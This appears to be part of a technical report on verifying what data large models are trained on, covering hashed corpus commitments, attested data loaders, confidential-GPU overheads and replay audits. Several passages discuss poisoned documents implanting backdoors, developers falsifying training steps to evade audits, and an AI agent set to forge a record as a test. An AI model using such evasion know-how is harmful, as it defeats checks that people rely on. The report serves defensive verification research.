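Carlini and colleagues assume that the user of the list is honest, but a verifier has to consider a developer that might train on stolen medical records and then blame a website for having changed. The best protection is for the developer to download everything once, store it, and commit to the stored bytes along with the address and date. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) uses the storage part of this approach. Its maintainers host the images themselves, which they can do because they understand the images to be in the public domain.

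If the developer is not allowed to keep copies, the attested loader can hash each image as it arrives and add the hash to the tree. This method has no waiting period, and nobody can repeat the check once the page has changed.

### Removing documents during a run

A developer may have to remove data from a corpus it has already committed to. LAION took LAION-5B, its list of five billion images, offline in December 2023 after a researcher found that it linked to child sexual abuse material. It released a version without the detected links in August 2024. Hong and colleagues, who recount this, also mention a person who found their own medical records through LAION-5B. A member of the project replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

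If the developer deletes d5, the published root still commits to its leaf. Proofs for the other documents still work because they need only the hash h5, not the text. But the loader needs a record that position 5 can no longer be used, and there are two good ways to provide one.

A signed exclusion list lets the developer remove samples from training without changing the Merkle root. The list gives each removed position, the reason for its removal, and the first update to which the removal applies. The loader logs a hash of the list and does not read those positions. The developer should usually publish only the hash, since a public list of illegal images would help people find them.

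The alternative is a new root with a stated difference. The developer replaces the leaf of d5 with a fixed marker, whose hash is *m*, and leaves every other leaf in place:

old root = H(h0123 ‖ H(H(h4 ‖ h5) ‖ h67))

new root = H(h0123 ‖ H(H(h4 ‖ *m*) ‖ h67))

Both calculations use the same three sibling hashes, so the verifier can see that only position 5 changed. In the large corpus, this proof takes at most 1,088 bytes per removed document. Leaving the gap is better than closing it and building a shorter tree, which would shift every later document and break the references in the log.

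Order-independent hashes make removal even simpler. In the earlier example with *q* = 101, one full pass gave 90, and the hash of d5 was 23. Dividing 90 by 23 modulo 101 gives 61, the expected value for a pass without d5. With the sums that Gan and Ghodsi use, the verifier subtracts instead. A single hash can cover a million removals, but a list is still needed to identify the removed documents.

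Deriving all salts from one key saves space but conflicts with deletion. The developer can still recompute the salt of d5 after deleting the text, and anyone with that salt can test guesses about the deleted record. A developer that expects deletion requests should store an independent salt for each document and delete it with the text. At 16 bytes each, 15 billion salts take up 240 gigabytes.

The loader should also compare the hashes of new documents with those of removed ones, or the same text could return at another position. Hong and colleagues found the same identity document on more than one image-hosting site, so taking down one copy left another that a crawler could reach. Comparing hashes won't catch altered copies.

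Removing a document doesn't undo earlier training on it. If the developer removes a document after batch 600,000 of a single pass, there is a 67% chance that the model has already trained on it. If it has, the log shows in which batch, and the developer could return to a checkpoint from before then, but this is rarely practical. With 100 contaminated documents at random positions in the run, the earliest would on average appear around batch 8,900, so the developer would have to repeat almost all of the training.

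Removals, like skipped batches, can be used to drop promised safety data, so each entry needs a reason. Replacements also need a rule. When *Public Domain 12M* has to replace an image, its maintainers choose a similar one from about 25 million others, using measures such as visual similarity and file size. In a training run, the substitute should get a new leaf that identifies the document it replaces, and the usual waiting period should apply.

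### Text generated during the run

If a language model writes new training documents during the run, the developer can commit to the finished text or to the recipe for producing it, meaning the generating model's weights, the prompts, the sampling settings and the random seeds.

| Question | Commitment to the output | Commitment to the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| What text did the loader deliver? | The verifier can check a copy | The verifier has to generate it again |
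| Can a scanner search the text before use? | Yes | Only after generating it |
| Which model wrote it? | Unknown | Known, if the output matches |
| Could a person have written or edited it? | Yes | No, if the output matches |
| Can the developer commit before the run? | No | Yes, if the generator already exists |

If the developer generates 150 million documents, or 1% of the corpus, storing them takes only about 0.6 terabytes. Re-creating them from the recipe is less reliable, because small rounding differences between GPUs can change one token, and all later tokens depend on it. If this happens once in 100,000 tokens, about 1% of honestly generated 1,000-token documents would fail to match, and a dishonest developer could hide 1.5 million handwritten documents among the failures.

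The developer should therefore commit to both the generated text and the inputs that produced it. An attested generator can write each document, put its hash in a new leaf with the seed and the hashes of the model and prompt, and pass the leaf to the corpus log. The verifier then learns the text's origin from the hardware's signature and needs to regenerate only a small sample. If the developer buys text generated by another company's model, it usually can't hash the weights and can commit only to the output.

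Developers commonly generate more text than they need and keep the best. If they keep one document in 16, the selection can carry four bits of information per kept document, or 75 megabytes over 150 million kept documents. The program that selects the documents should be part of the measured code, and the log should include the number of rejected attempts.

The waiting period doesn't work when the generator is the model being trained, as in reinforcement learning. The model's weights at update 500,000 don't exist a day earlier, and holding its answers for a day would mean training on answers from an older version. The developer can still commit to the tasks, the scoring program and the rule for seeds a day in advance, but it can commit to the answers only when it uses them, with a hash of the weights that produced them. The verifier needs those exact weights to check an answer later. If the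 developer saves a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, it has the weights for only one update in 1,000 and has to repeat the training steps since the last checkpoint to recover any others.

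## What built systems cost to run

All the checks described so far take computing time and may leave expensive GPUs idle. Researchers have built several systems that do part of this work, and their measurements give a rough idea of the overhead for a large run.

The earliest of them is *Laminator*, which Duddu, Gunn and Asokan presented in 2024. It runs a whole operation, such as training a classifier, inside an Intel SGX enclave, measures the inputs and outputs, and has the hardware sign the measurements. It uses only the CPU and keeps everything in the enclave, so it cannot handle large language models. The three researchers later helped build PAL\*M to remove these limits.

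| System | Hardware | Workload tested | What it hashes | When it checks | Who has to be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laminator | Intel SGX, no GPU | Classifiers | Inputs and outputs of an operation | During the operation | Intel |
| PAL\*M | Intel TDX, one NVIDIA H100 | Training GPT-2, fine-tuning models of up to 8 billion parameters | Each record the loader reads | Hashes at each read, compares at the end | Intel and NVIDIA |
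| VerifiableFL | AMD SEV-SNP, up to four H100s | GPT-2 and five smaller models | Disk blocks, inputs and outputs of each step | Blocks at each read, signed records afterwards | AMD and NVIDIA |
| Sentry | One NVIDIA RTX A6000 | Loading small image and text datasets | Each sample in GPU memory | Hashes each batch, compares at the end | The user and the data suppliers |
| Atlas | TEEs, with the GPU outside the trusted part | Fine-tuning BERT and a model that ranks search results | Whole files | At each stage of development | Hardware makers, log operator and verifiers |

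None of these systems combines a corpus root published before the run, a log of every batch, and a run of frontier size. VerifiableFL commits to each dataset with a hash tree, but its signed records cover rounds of training, each containing many batches.

Four of the five systems rely on trusted hardware because the cryptographic alternative is so slow. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a zero-knowledge system that takes about 15 minutes to verify one training iteration of VGG11, a small image model. At that speed, verifying 894,000 updates would take about 25 years.

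### The cost of hashing each record

To test PAL\*M, Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 572,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Training took 401 minutes without hashing. When the whole dataset fitted in protected memory, hashing it once added about three seconds, or 0.014%. When the loader read the data from disk and hashed each sequence separately, training took 425 minutes, an overhead of 5.61%.

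These percentages are shares of the total running time, including the hashing. This makes little difference for training, but it matters for preprocessing, where the published overhead of 37.64% means the job took 60% longer than it would have without hashing.

| Operation | Time per record without hashing | Hashing per record | Overhead, data on disk | Overhead, data in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
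| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 299 ms | 2.36 ms | 1.40% | 0.19% |
| Training GPT-2 | 42 ms | 2.44 ms | 5.61% | 0.014% |
| Preprocessing text | 2.6 ms | 2.57 ms | 37.64% | 0.44% |
| Computing text statistics | 2.2 ms | 2.54 ms | 42.50% | 0.021% |

The times per record without hashing are the running times divided by the number of records each worker handled. Hashing took between 2.3 and 2.6 milliseconds per record in all the tests, so the overhead depends on how much other work the job does on each record. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters takes more than a hundred times as long per record as hashing. Preprocessing a record takes as long as hashing it, but adding hashing didn't double the preprocessing job's running time, probably because the loader prepares some records while the program is busy with others.

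The highest published overhead for fine-tuning is 2.27%, for Phi-4-Mini. However, the running times reported with it, 170.48 minutes with hashing and 168.16 without, correspond to an overhead of only 1.4%.

Almost none of the 2.4 milliseconds goes into SHA-256. Hashing the 2.74-gigabyte GPT-2 dataset in one piece took about two seconds, compared with 24 minutes record by record. The difference comes from the multiset hash, which needs arithmetic with 2,048-bit numbers for every record. A version based on elliptic curves cut the hashing time for text statistics by 47%, but its running time depends on the data and could leak information, so the researchers recommend it only for public datasets.

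Hashing the large run's 1.83 billion sequences would take about 1,240 core-hours at 2.44 milliseconds each. Over 90 days, that would use a little more than half of one processor core. If 256 machines each load eight sequences per batch, each machine would spend about 20 milliseconds per batch on hashing. Even if training paused for the hashing, a nine-second batch would take only 0.2% longer.

This extrapolation leaves out several costs:

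- It counts sequences, not documents. Hashing all 15 billion documents separately would take about 10,200 core-hours.
- An attested program also has to preprocess the corpus and link the multiset hash to the Merkle root. The linking step took 3.65 milliseconds per record in PAL\*M, or about 15,200 core-hours for 15 billion documents. The developer needs to do this only once.
- Hashing can make the GPU wait. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B took 3.7 minutes longer with PAL\*M, although the hashing itself took only 2.2 minutes.
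- Writing batch records, collecting them from all the machines and recovering from crashes also take time.

The longer sequences matter much less. A sequence of 8,192 tokens takes up about 32 kilobytes, which SHA-256 can process in some 20 microseconds.

According to Chantasantitam and colleagues, their method also requires the loader to read every record exactly once. More processors would not remove this limit, so a developer who skips batches after a jump in the loss, or repeats high-quality sources, needs either another way to compute the expected hash or a Merkle tree.

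### The cost of hashing the whole corpus

Guo and colleagues measured SHA-256 speed inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD hardware. Hashing one gigabyte took 687 milliseconds, which is about 1.46 gigabytes per second. At that speed, one core would need 11.5 hours to hash the 60 terabytes of text in the large corpus. The inner nodes of the hash tree add about two terabytes of input after padding, which would take another 22 minutes.

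Reading the text is slower than hashing it. The disk in the experiments delivers at most 200 megabytes per second, so reading 60 terabytes from one such disk would take about three and a half days. A developer would spread the corpus over many disks and hash the parts in parallel, which would take under an hour with a hundred such disks.

The same measurement can be used to estimate the compute needed to check every document against the tree during training. If the loader keeps the upper levels of the tree in memory, it hashes the document and ten inner nodes for each check. For 15 billion documents this takes about 15 core-hours, compared with 10,200 for multiset hashing. The estimate is optimistic, because starting each hash adds time when a program hashes many short inputs, and the loader also has to fetch the sibling hashes from disk. But even if the true figure were ten times as high,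 inclusion proofs would take far less compute than multiset hashing.

Atlas needs only the simplest form of hashing. Spoczynski and colleagues designed it for developers who get datasets and models from other organisations or who rent computers. At each stage of development, it makes signed records that follow C2PA, a standard first used to trace the origin of photographs and news material. A transparency service stores the records and gives verifiers the information they need to check them.

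Hashing whole files takes little compute, since a program reads each file only once per stage. For the large corpus, each stage would need roughly the 11.5 core-hours calculated above. But this approach leaves the time-of-check to time-of-use gap open in Atlas.

Searching a dataset for unwanted content takes much more compute than hashing it. Guo and colleagues ran a toxic-text filter, a classifier with 38 million parameters, inside a confidential virtual machine with an H100. It took 257 seconds to process a quarter of Wikitext103, or about 25 million tokens, which added 2% to the time for training GPT-2. At that rate, filtering 15 trillion tokens would take about 43,000 machine-hours, or nearly two days on a thousand such machines. A developer can accept doing this once before a large training run, but might object to repeating it for each new question from a verifier.

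### Checked disks and signed training steps

VerifiableFL splits each round of training among several confidential virtual machines. One trains the model on a participant's data, another adds noise to protect privacy, and others combine the participants' results. Each step ends with a signed record, and an auditor later connects these records into a graph.

With four participants, training GPT-2 was almost 10% slower than on ordinary virtual machines. Confidential virtual machines without the signed records slowed the same training by about 4%, so the records and the splitting into steps account for the rest. The slowdown was greatest, at 11%, for LeNet, a very small image model for which the training itself takes little time. These figures include the slowdown from confidential computing, whereas those for PAL\*M leave it out because their baseline also ran in a confidential virtual machine.

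Creating and signing a report took 4 milliseconds with the virtual security chip that Guo and colleagues used, and under 7 milliseconds with AMD's own security processor. At 7 milliseconds, getting a hardware-signed report for each of the 894,000 batches would add less than two hours to the whole run. At PAL\*M's one second per report, the same schedule would add about ten days, so a developer with that hardware would do better to request reports less often.

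A larger overhead in VerifiableFL came from moving data between the virtual machines. For GPT-2, coordination and communication took 17% of the running time, mostly because the system repeatedly packs, sends and unpacks the model. A loader avoids most of this overhead because it passes on batches, which are far smaller than the model.

Sequential disk reads were 62% slower when *dm-verity* checked every block. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the hash tree, but they compared a confidential virtual machine with an ordinary one, so some of the difference may come from slower disk access in confidential virtual machines.

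Even this slow disk would have enough throughput for text. The large run reads 60 terabytes in 90 days, or about 7.7 megabytes per second, and a disk that reads 200 megabytes per second still delivers 76 after losing 62% of its speed. Random reads, which the experiment did not test, could be a problem. A full shuffle reads about 1,900 separate documents per second, and the operating system may also have to fetch a block of hashes for each one. This could bring the total to roughly 3,900 disk operations per second, close to the test disk's limit of 5,000. Storing the corpus as ready-made sequences would reduce the total to about 470. Image and video datasets need far more data per second, so checked disks could slow their loading noticeably.

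### Hashing on the GPU

Sentry hashes data on the GPU after the data reaches GPU memory. Gan and Ghodsi compared this with hashing on the CPU, using CIFAR10 (small images) and HellaSwag (short texts). They measured the share of data loading and preparation time spent on hashing and checking signatures, with batches of 32 samples.

| Dataset | Hashing on the CPU | Hashing on the GPU |
|---|---|---|
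| CIFAR10 (images) | 41% | 13% |
| HellaSwag (text) | 76% | 5% |

The CPU share is higher for text because text needs little other processing. The program only pads texts to equal length, while it resizes, rotates and crops images. These shares cover only data preparation, so the effect on a whole training run would be much smaller, particularly if the loader prepares the next batch while the model trains on the current one.

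Sentry is unsuitable as evidence against a developer because its threat model assumes that the user runs the check correctly. It protects an honest user against someone who tampers with a dataset on a website, in transit or on the user's disk. A developer who wants to train on stolen medical records can change the program to report the expected totals. To prevent this, the hashing code would have to run in an attested virtual machine with a GPU in confidential mode. Gan and Ghodsi suggest secure enclaves on GPUs as a way to relax their assumption of an honest user.

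Moving data hashing to the GPU has little benefit for a large text run, because it already takes so little CPU time. GPU hashing could be more useful for checkpoints, which must be hashed for the restart records. At the speed Guo and colleagues measured, one core takes 137 seconds to hash a 200-gigabyte model. With a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, this adds up to 34 hours over the run if training stops for each hash.

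For GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, an A100 GPU computed a SHA-256 tree over the weights about 52 times as fast as the CPU computed an ordinary hash. The GPU can also hash the weights without copying them first, using only 54 megabytes of extra memory. A similar speedup would cut the 34 hours to about 40 minutes.

### Confidential mode on current GPUs

The largest measured overhead comes from confidential mode itself. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX, using the same disks, data and GPUs with confidential mode on and off. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai.

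| Model trained on eight GPUs | Time per step, ordinary | Time per step, confidential | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the model's parts. If the same 13% overhead applied to the large run, it would take almost 12 days longer or need correspondingly more GPUs. Running a finished model adds far less overhead, about 1 to 3% with well-chosen settings, so a developer who budgets for training with that figure will badly underestimate the overhead.

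The whole slowdown in training comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, while the arithmetic inside each GPU runs at the usual speed. The GPUs share the work on every batch and constantly exchange intermediate results. Encryption reduced the speed of direct copies between them by 11 to 18% and increased the time for a small message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

Sending text batches to the GPU adds little to this overhead. In one test, encryption slowed the link from the processor to the GPU from 51.6 to 3.5 gigabytes per second. But a whole batch is only 67 megabytes, so it would cross even a single encrypted link in about 20 milliseconds.

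Confidential mode also takes away tools that engineers use to speed up training. It disables NVIDIA's tracing of GPU operations and makes the usual GPU timers unreliable, because an attacker could learn secrets from precise timings. A developer can tune the code in ordinary mode first, but has fewer tools for finding problems that appear only in confidential mode.

In one test of this mode, Asad and Grunseid at first measured a 16% slowdown when the true figure was 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state. They restarted the server between runs to avoid this. Small differences between published overheads may therefore reflect test conditions more than the systems themselves.

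### From one server to thousands of machines

All of these measurements come from small models, a single server or a few virtual machines. Hashing adds relatively less overhead with a larger model, because the GPUs do more work on each record. But delays too small to notice on one server can become significant with more machines.

Suppose a check delays a machine by one second in one batch out of a thousand, perhaps because a disk is slow to deliver a block of hashes. On a single machine with nine-second batches, this slows training by about 0.01%. If 256 machines share each batch, they all have to wait for the slowest, and at least one is late in 23% of batches, so the average slowdown rises to about 2.5%. A test on one GPU cannot detect this larger slowdown, and average hashing times such as those for PAL\*M don't show how often long delays occur.

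Guo and colleagues found that VerifiableFL's throughput rose almost in proportion to the number of participants, from one to four. This gives only limited reassurance about the large run, because their participants trained separately and combined their models after each of ten rounds, while the large run's machines have to exchange gradients in each of 894,000 updates.

Auditing looks more manageable at scale. In a simulation with 100 participants and 1,000 rounds, a small virtual machine checked all the signatures and connected the records in 19 seconds, and the records took up 162 megabytes. If each of 256 machines signed a record for every batch, the same audit would take about 12 hours and the records would take up about 370 gigabytes. Combining the machines' records into one signed record per batch would greatly reduce both the time and the storage.

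Confidential virtual machines could take longer to start and restart, but Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long one takes to start or to prove its identity. When a machine in a large run fails, its replacement has to do both before training can continue, and the other machines may sit idle until then. The total delay therefore depends on how often machines fail, which is hard to estimate from a test lasting a few hours.

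Traffic between servers is the greatest uncertainty. Large clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. Confidential mode blocks this on the Blackwell server, so data must go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the second GPU. Each GPU's encrypted link to its CPU carries about 10 gigabytes per second at best, and adding CPU threads does not make it faster.

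For a rough estimate, suppose each eight-GPU server holds a copy of a model with 100 billion parameters. The gradients take up 200 gigabytes, or 25 per GPU, and a common method of averaging them across servers makes each GPU send and receive about twice that amount. At 10 gigabytes per second, the exchange would take at least five seconds of every nine-second batch. Developers can overlap part of the exchange with other work or divide the model differently, so the actual overhead could be much lower, but it could also be far above the 13% measured inside one server.

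Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers. They expect a new standard called TDISP to solve the problem by bringing network cards into the protected area along with the GPUs, but the hardware and drivers they tested did not yet support it.

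## Experiments on detecting data the log does not declare

The systems described so far record which data a loader reads or delivers. In a cluster of thousands of machines, a developer may still find a way to train the model on data that the log does not record. Undeclared documents change the weights, so a verifier can look for such changes with a replay check, which repeats a recorded training step with the logged batch and compares the result with the recorded weights.

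### Repeating a recorded step

An update turns the weights *θ*ₜ, the optimizer state *s*ₜ and the batch *d*ₜ into new weights and a new optimizer state:

(*θ*ₜ₊₁, *s*ₜ₊₁) = *f*(*θ*ₜ, *s*ₜ, *d*ₜ)

To replay a training step, the verifier gets all three inputs from the developer, checks them against the hashes in the log, runs *f*, and compares the result with the recorded *θ*ₜ₊₁ and *s*ₜ₊₁. Suppose the third batch of the small corpus secretly contained a medical record as well as d4 and d5. The record would slightly change the weight update, so a verifier who trained on d4 and d5 alone would get different weights from the recorded ones.

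Replaying every step would take as much compute as the original training. Choi and colleagues point out that a government working this way would have to spend as much on audits as all AI developers spend on training. The verifier therefore replays a random selection, which it must draw after the developer has committed to every state. If each step has a probability *p* of selection, the chance of catching at least one of *k* falsified steps is

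1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

| Falsified steps | Chance of detection, *p* = 1% | Chance of detection, *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 50 | 39% | 99.5% |
| 250 | 92% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | over 99.99% |

The formula counts steps rather than documents. A batch in the large run holds pieces of about 17,000 documents, so all 250 of the poisoned documents that were enough to implant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments would fit into one batch. If they were all placed there, a verifier who replays 1% of the steps would miss them 99% of the time. It is uncertain whether poisoning a single batch would implant a backdoor as well as spreading the documents over many.

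Storage limits which steps a verifier can replay. Storing the weights of a 100-billion-parameter model after each of 894,000 updates would take about 180 petabytes. Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 updates reduces this to 180 terabytes plus the optimizer states, but the verifier then has to replay whole segments of 1,000 steps. Replaying nine of the 894 segments, or 1% of the run, takes about 22 hours on a cluster as fast as the developer's. The verifier would then have about a 92% chance of finding a falsified step if the developer had scattered 250 of them at random, since they would fall in about 218 different segments, but a 1% chance if all 250 were in the same segment.

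### Proof-of-learning and the overfitting test

Replay checks of this kind began as a way to settle who owns a model. Jia and colleagues proposed *proof-of-learning* in 2021. As Choi and colleagues describe it, someone who claims to have trained a model gives the verifier a transcript containing the order of the data and a series of checkpoints, and the verifier retrains between some of them. Someone who stole only the final weights would have to fabricate the data order and the earlier checkpoints.

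The scheme was meant to stop forgers who use less compute than the original training took, and later papers found weaknesses even against these forgers. A developer that wants to hide some of its data has already done the training and may be willing to use more compute to produce a false transcript. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud therefore set a stricter goal in 2023, *proof-of-training-data*, under which no feasible amount of computation should produce a false transcript that passes. Their seed commitment makes it hard to find a second dataset that leads to the same weights. They also found a test that needs little enough compute to run on every segment, based on a model's tendency to overfit to documents it has just seen.

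For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they define memorization as

M(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on *d*

A high value means the model predicts *d* better than comparable text it has never trained on. The main experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, memorization of a segment's documents was highest at the first checkpoint after that segment, then slowly declined. The researchers saw the same pattern in Pythia models, and it was clearer at 1 billion parameters than at 70 million.

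A verifier can thus check whether each checkpoint came after training on the data that the transcript lists for it. Testing 1% of the documents is enough, and the tests take about 1.3% of the training compute. In one experiment, the researchers simulated a developer that joins the records of two runs after the ninth checkpoint. The later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier segments, and the weights changed abruptly at the join.

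The test can also estimate how many of the declared documents the developer skipped. The verifier measures how much M rises over a segment for declared and held-out documents, then counts the declared documents whose increase falls within the lowest tenth of held-out increases. Documents that the model trained on rarely fall that low, but about 10% of skipped documents would, as held-out ones do. If 2% of the declared documents fall that low, the developer can have skipped at most about 20% of them. The researchers simulated developers that skipped 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of the data, with 20 random seeds, and the estimate consistently distinguished honest segments from those with missing data. Because the estimate is only an upper limit, the verifier still has to retrain a suspicious segment to confirm that documents are missing.

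This test usefully supplements a loading log because it would expose a developer that runs an attested loader but discards the batches. It requires only the checkpoints and a sample of the declared documents, with no trusted hardware.

The overfitting test is much worse at finding additions, since the verifier cannot measure memorization of a document it doesn't know about. Choi and colleagues added data to a single segment, either 50% more of the same kind of web text or 5% computer code. The test detected neither addition, but the weights moved noticeably further than in neighbouring segments, and retraining the segment then confirmed the addition. The smaller addition was still about 25 million tokens, roughly a hundred times the size of the 250 poisoned documents. The researchers say their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors or copyright violations.

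The distance the weights move is also a weak signal against a careful developer, who can leave out as much declared data as they secretly add. The test for skipped documents may detect the omission, but it is less reliable near the end of training, when the learning rate is low and memorization appears weaker.

### Why GPUs may not repeat a result exactly

Retraining a segment honestly usually gives slightly different weights. Computers store most numbers in training with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of additions affects the result. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with 16-bit numbers, whose largest value is 65,504:

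(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

In the second line, −65,503 has no exact 16-bit representation and rounds back to −65,504, so the 1 disappears.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) attributes the differences in results between GPU types to how they divide work among their cores, how they break up matrix multiplications, and their memory caches. Software settings that make results repeatable on one type don't remove these differences. Two models trained on different GPUs can reach similar accuracy and still disagree on many individual predictions.

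GPU models also differ in their circuits. Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two short lists of numbers on two NVIDIA GPUs and got 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. They aimed to reproduce such results exactly on a CPU, knowing only which GPU model was used. NVIDIA does not fully document how its matrix units add and round, so the researchers inferred it by testing chosen inputs. To find the order of additions, for example, they made some of the products huge values that cancel out and the rest tiny values. If the total equals the sum of the tiny values, the hardware must have added the huge values to each other first. They used other inputs to find the internal precision and the direction of rounding.

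Their simulator matched the GPUs bit for bit in every test. The tests covered three generations of NVIDIA hardware and both 16-bit and 8-bit formats, and included multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. With exact reproduction, the verifier could reject any difference.

However, a training step contains more than matrix multiplications. The developer also has to fix the order of operations in its software, including, in a large run, the order in which machines add up their gradients. Speed is a bigger obstacle. Processing one batch of 16.8 million tokens through a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 10¹⁹ operations. A processor that performs 10 trillion operations per second would need 12 days, and simulating the GPU's rounding would take longer still. The method is probably more useful for settling a dispute about one matrix multiplication than for replaying thousands of steps.

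An earlier approach makes the outputs of different GPUs match by rounding intermediate results and storing the rounding decisions. *OVIG* estimates that such a method needs about 1,149 times as much storage as its own.

### Replaying 1% of updates during the run

Liu and Sharma avoid most of the trouble with rounding by replaying a step immediately, on the same GPU. Their recording program handles each update in this order:

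1. It records a hash of the batch, a fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the optimizer state.
2. The training program performs the update, and the recording program adds a fingerprint of the new weights and a hash of the new optimizer state.
3. The recording program computes a random number from everything recorded so far, including the verifier's random number. In 1% of cases, this number triggers a replay.
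4. In a replay, the program restores the old state, runs the declared update function on the recorded batch, and compares the results.

The signed chain of records commits the trainer to the outcome in the second step, before anyone can know whether a replay will follow.

Restoring the old state does not require a stored checkpoint. The program copies the optimizer state to main memory while the GPU is busy and recovers the old weights by subtracting the update from the new ones. To save more time, it can copy the state only every *N* updates and replay from the last copy. If copying takes a time *γ* and repeating an update takes a time *ε*, the average extra time per update is

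*γ*/*N* + ½*εp*(*N* − 1)

which is smallest when *N* is about √(2*γ*/*εp*). If copying takes as long as an update and *p* is 1%, the best interval is 14 updates, and the extra time comes to about 14%.

To compute the fingerprint, the program projects each weight matrix by multiplying it by a fixed, much narrower matrix, then hashes the result. This is fast enough to do at every update. If the projection reduces a row of four weights to two numbers, a change that leaves both numbers the same has to involve at least three of the weights. In general, anyone who alters a row without changing its *l* projected numbers has to change at least *l* + 1 of its weights, which leaves more changes to find in a replay.

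Liu and Sharma simulated trainers that inserted undeclared sequences, omitted declared ones, or replaced them with others. At the rates of tampering that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning, replaying 1% of updates detected all three kinds of change almost every time, and the results closely matched the theoretical probabilities. The method of Choi and colleagues detected fewer of these changes and was unreliable for insertions. In another experiment, an attacker who knew the projections tried to change a finished model's output on chosen sequences without altering the projections or the model's behaviour on ordinary text. The fingerprint detected every attempt shown in the results.

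The simulated trainers spread their falsifications evenly over the run. Sampling works best under these conditions, so the results give little evidence about how well it would detect a trainer that falsifies one or two updates.

The formal proof also guarantees less than the experiments suggest. In its worst case, a falsified update changes only a few weights, in a way that the projection misses, and leaves the optimizer state unchanged. Detection then depends on comparing a single randomly chosen weight, which in a model with 2 billion weights would almost never be one of the few that changed. Undeclared data is unlikely to have such a narrow effect, because it normally changes a large share of the weights and, with common optimizers, also changes the optimizer state, which the replay compares in full.

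A trainer might also repeat a run until no replay hits a falsified step. Liu and Sharma estimate that this would take 100 full runs on average, but the number depends on how many steps the trainer falsifies. By the formula above, a trainer who falsifies one step nearly always needs only one run, while falsifying 250 steps takes about 12 runs and falsifying 1,000 takes about 23,000. Liu and Sharma's rule that the verifier registers one attempt per random number is therefore essential for small falsifications.

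The researchers measured the overhead on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest model on two H100 GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much GPU memory. A 19% slowdown would add 17 days to the 90-day run. It is unknown whether the overhead would stay the same on thousands of GPUs. Overhead was lowest where GPUs already spent time exchanging data, because the program could do its copying during those pauses, and large clusters have many such pauses.

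All of these results assume that the trainer cannot forge the output of the obfuscated recording program or change the program unnoticed. The program shares a Python interpreter with the trainer's code, and Liu and Sharma describe their defences against interference there as best-effort. As a test, they gave the software to an AI agent and told it to produce a convincing false record. It had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit and do not claim that the program is fully secure.

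A failed eight-hour attempt is weak evidence that the recording program would withstand a company that can assign a team to the problem for months. The team would only need to understand a program that it can run, pause and inspect as often as it likes, whereas attested hardware would require it to extract a key from a chip or find a flaw in the chip's isolation. The software approach does work on GPUs that have no confidential mode, and it doesn't depend on a chip maker. A developer with suitable hardware could combine the two by running the recording program inside a TEE.

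### Replay with a measured tolerance

A verifier that replays steps later on other hardware has to accept small differences, so it needs a threshold above which a difference indicates cheating. Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the retrained and recorded weights by the distance that the weights moved during the segment, and accept the result if the ratio is small enough. This ratio can be small even when a few weights differ greatly, because it combines all the weights into one number.

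*OVIG* compares gradients instead. The provider, which adapts an existing model for the model's owner, saves the model's state every *s* steps and publishes a Merkle root over these states when training ends. Members of a committee then replay randomly selected intervals between saved states, using the committed data and the fixed batch schedule. For each interval, they compute one gradient at the end point of their replay and another at the provider's end point, and compare the two across the whole distribution of differences.

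The researchers measured the limits during honest training on ten types of GPU from NVIDIA and AMD. In the attack experiments, they multiplied these limits by three as a safety margin. Honest runs exceeded even the original limits in at most 0.43% of steps. When the researchers reused the wider limits for a different dataset, the false alarm rate rose to 1.1% in the worst case.

They then had a provider cheat in 200 of 1,000 intervals. It dropped a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, secretly computed with lower precision, or changed the input slightly, for example by one token of text. The check detected every case, and the differences were typically hundreds to millions of times the limits.

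In a more demanding experiment, the attacker knew the limits and tried to change particular predictions without exceeding them. Without any check, the attacker changed 86 of 100 chosen predictions in Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. The overfitting test of Choi and colleagues did not reduce this number. Comparing distances between weights, in the style of proof-of-learning, stopped the attack when the verifier checked each step, but allowed all 100 changes when the verifier checked intervals of 2,000 steps. With the gradient limits, the attacker changed no predictions in either case. Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the attack, because accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in a related test.

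These results apply to intervals that the committee replays. In the recommended setting, it replays 5% of all intervals, which adds 14.3% to the computing time. A provider that cheats in one interval then escapes detection 95% of the time, and *OVIG* relies on a deposit to make cheating unprofitable. With a 5% chance of detection and a 0.5% risk of falsely rejecting an honest provider, its formula requires the deposit plus the provider's fee to exceed about 21 times the private benefit of cheating. The deposit in the paper's example is 493 US dollars. For a developer that expects to gain a billion dollars from stolen data, the deposit would have to be around 21 billion dollars.

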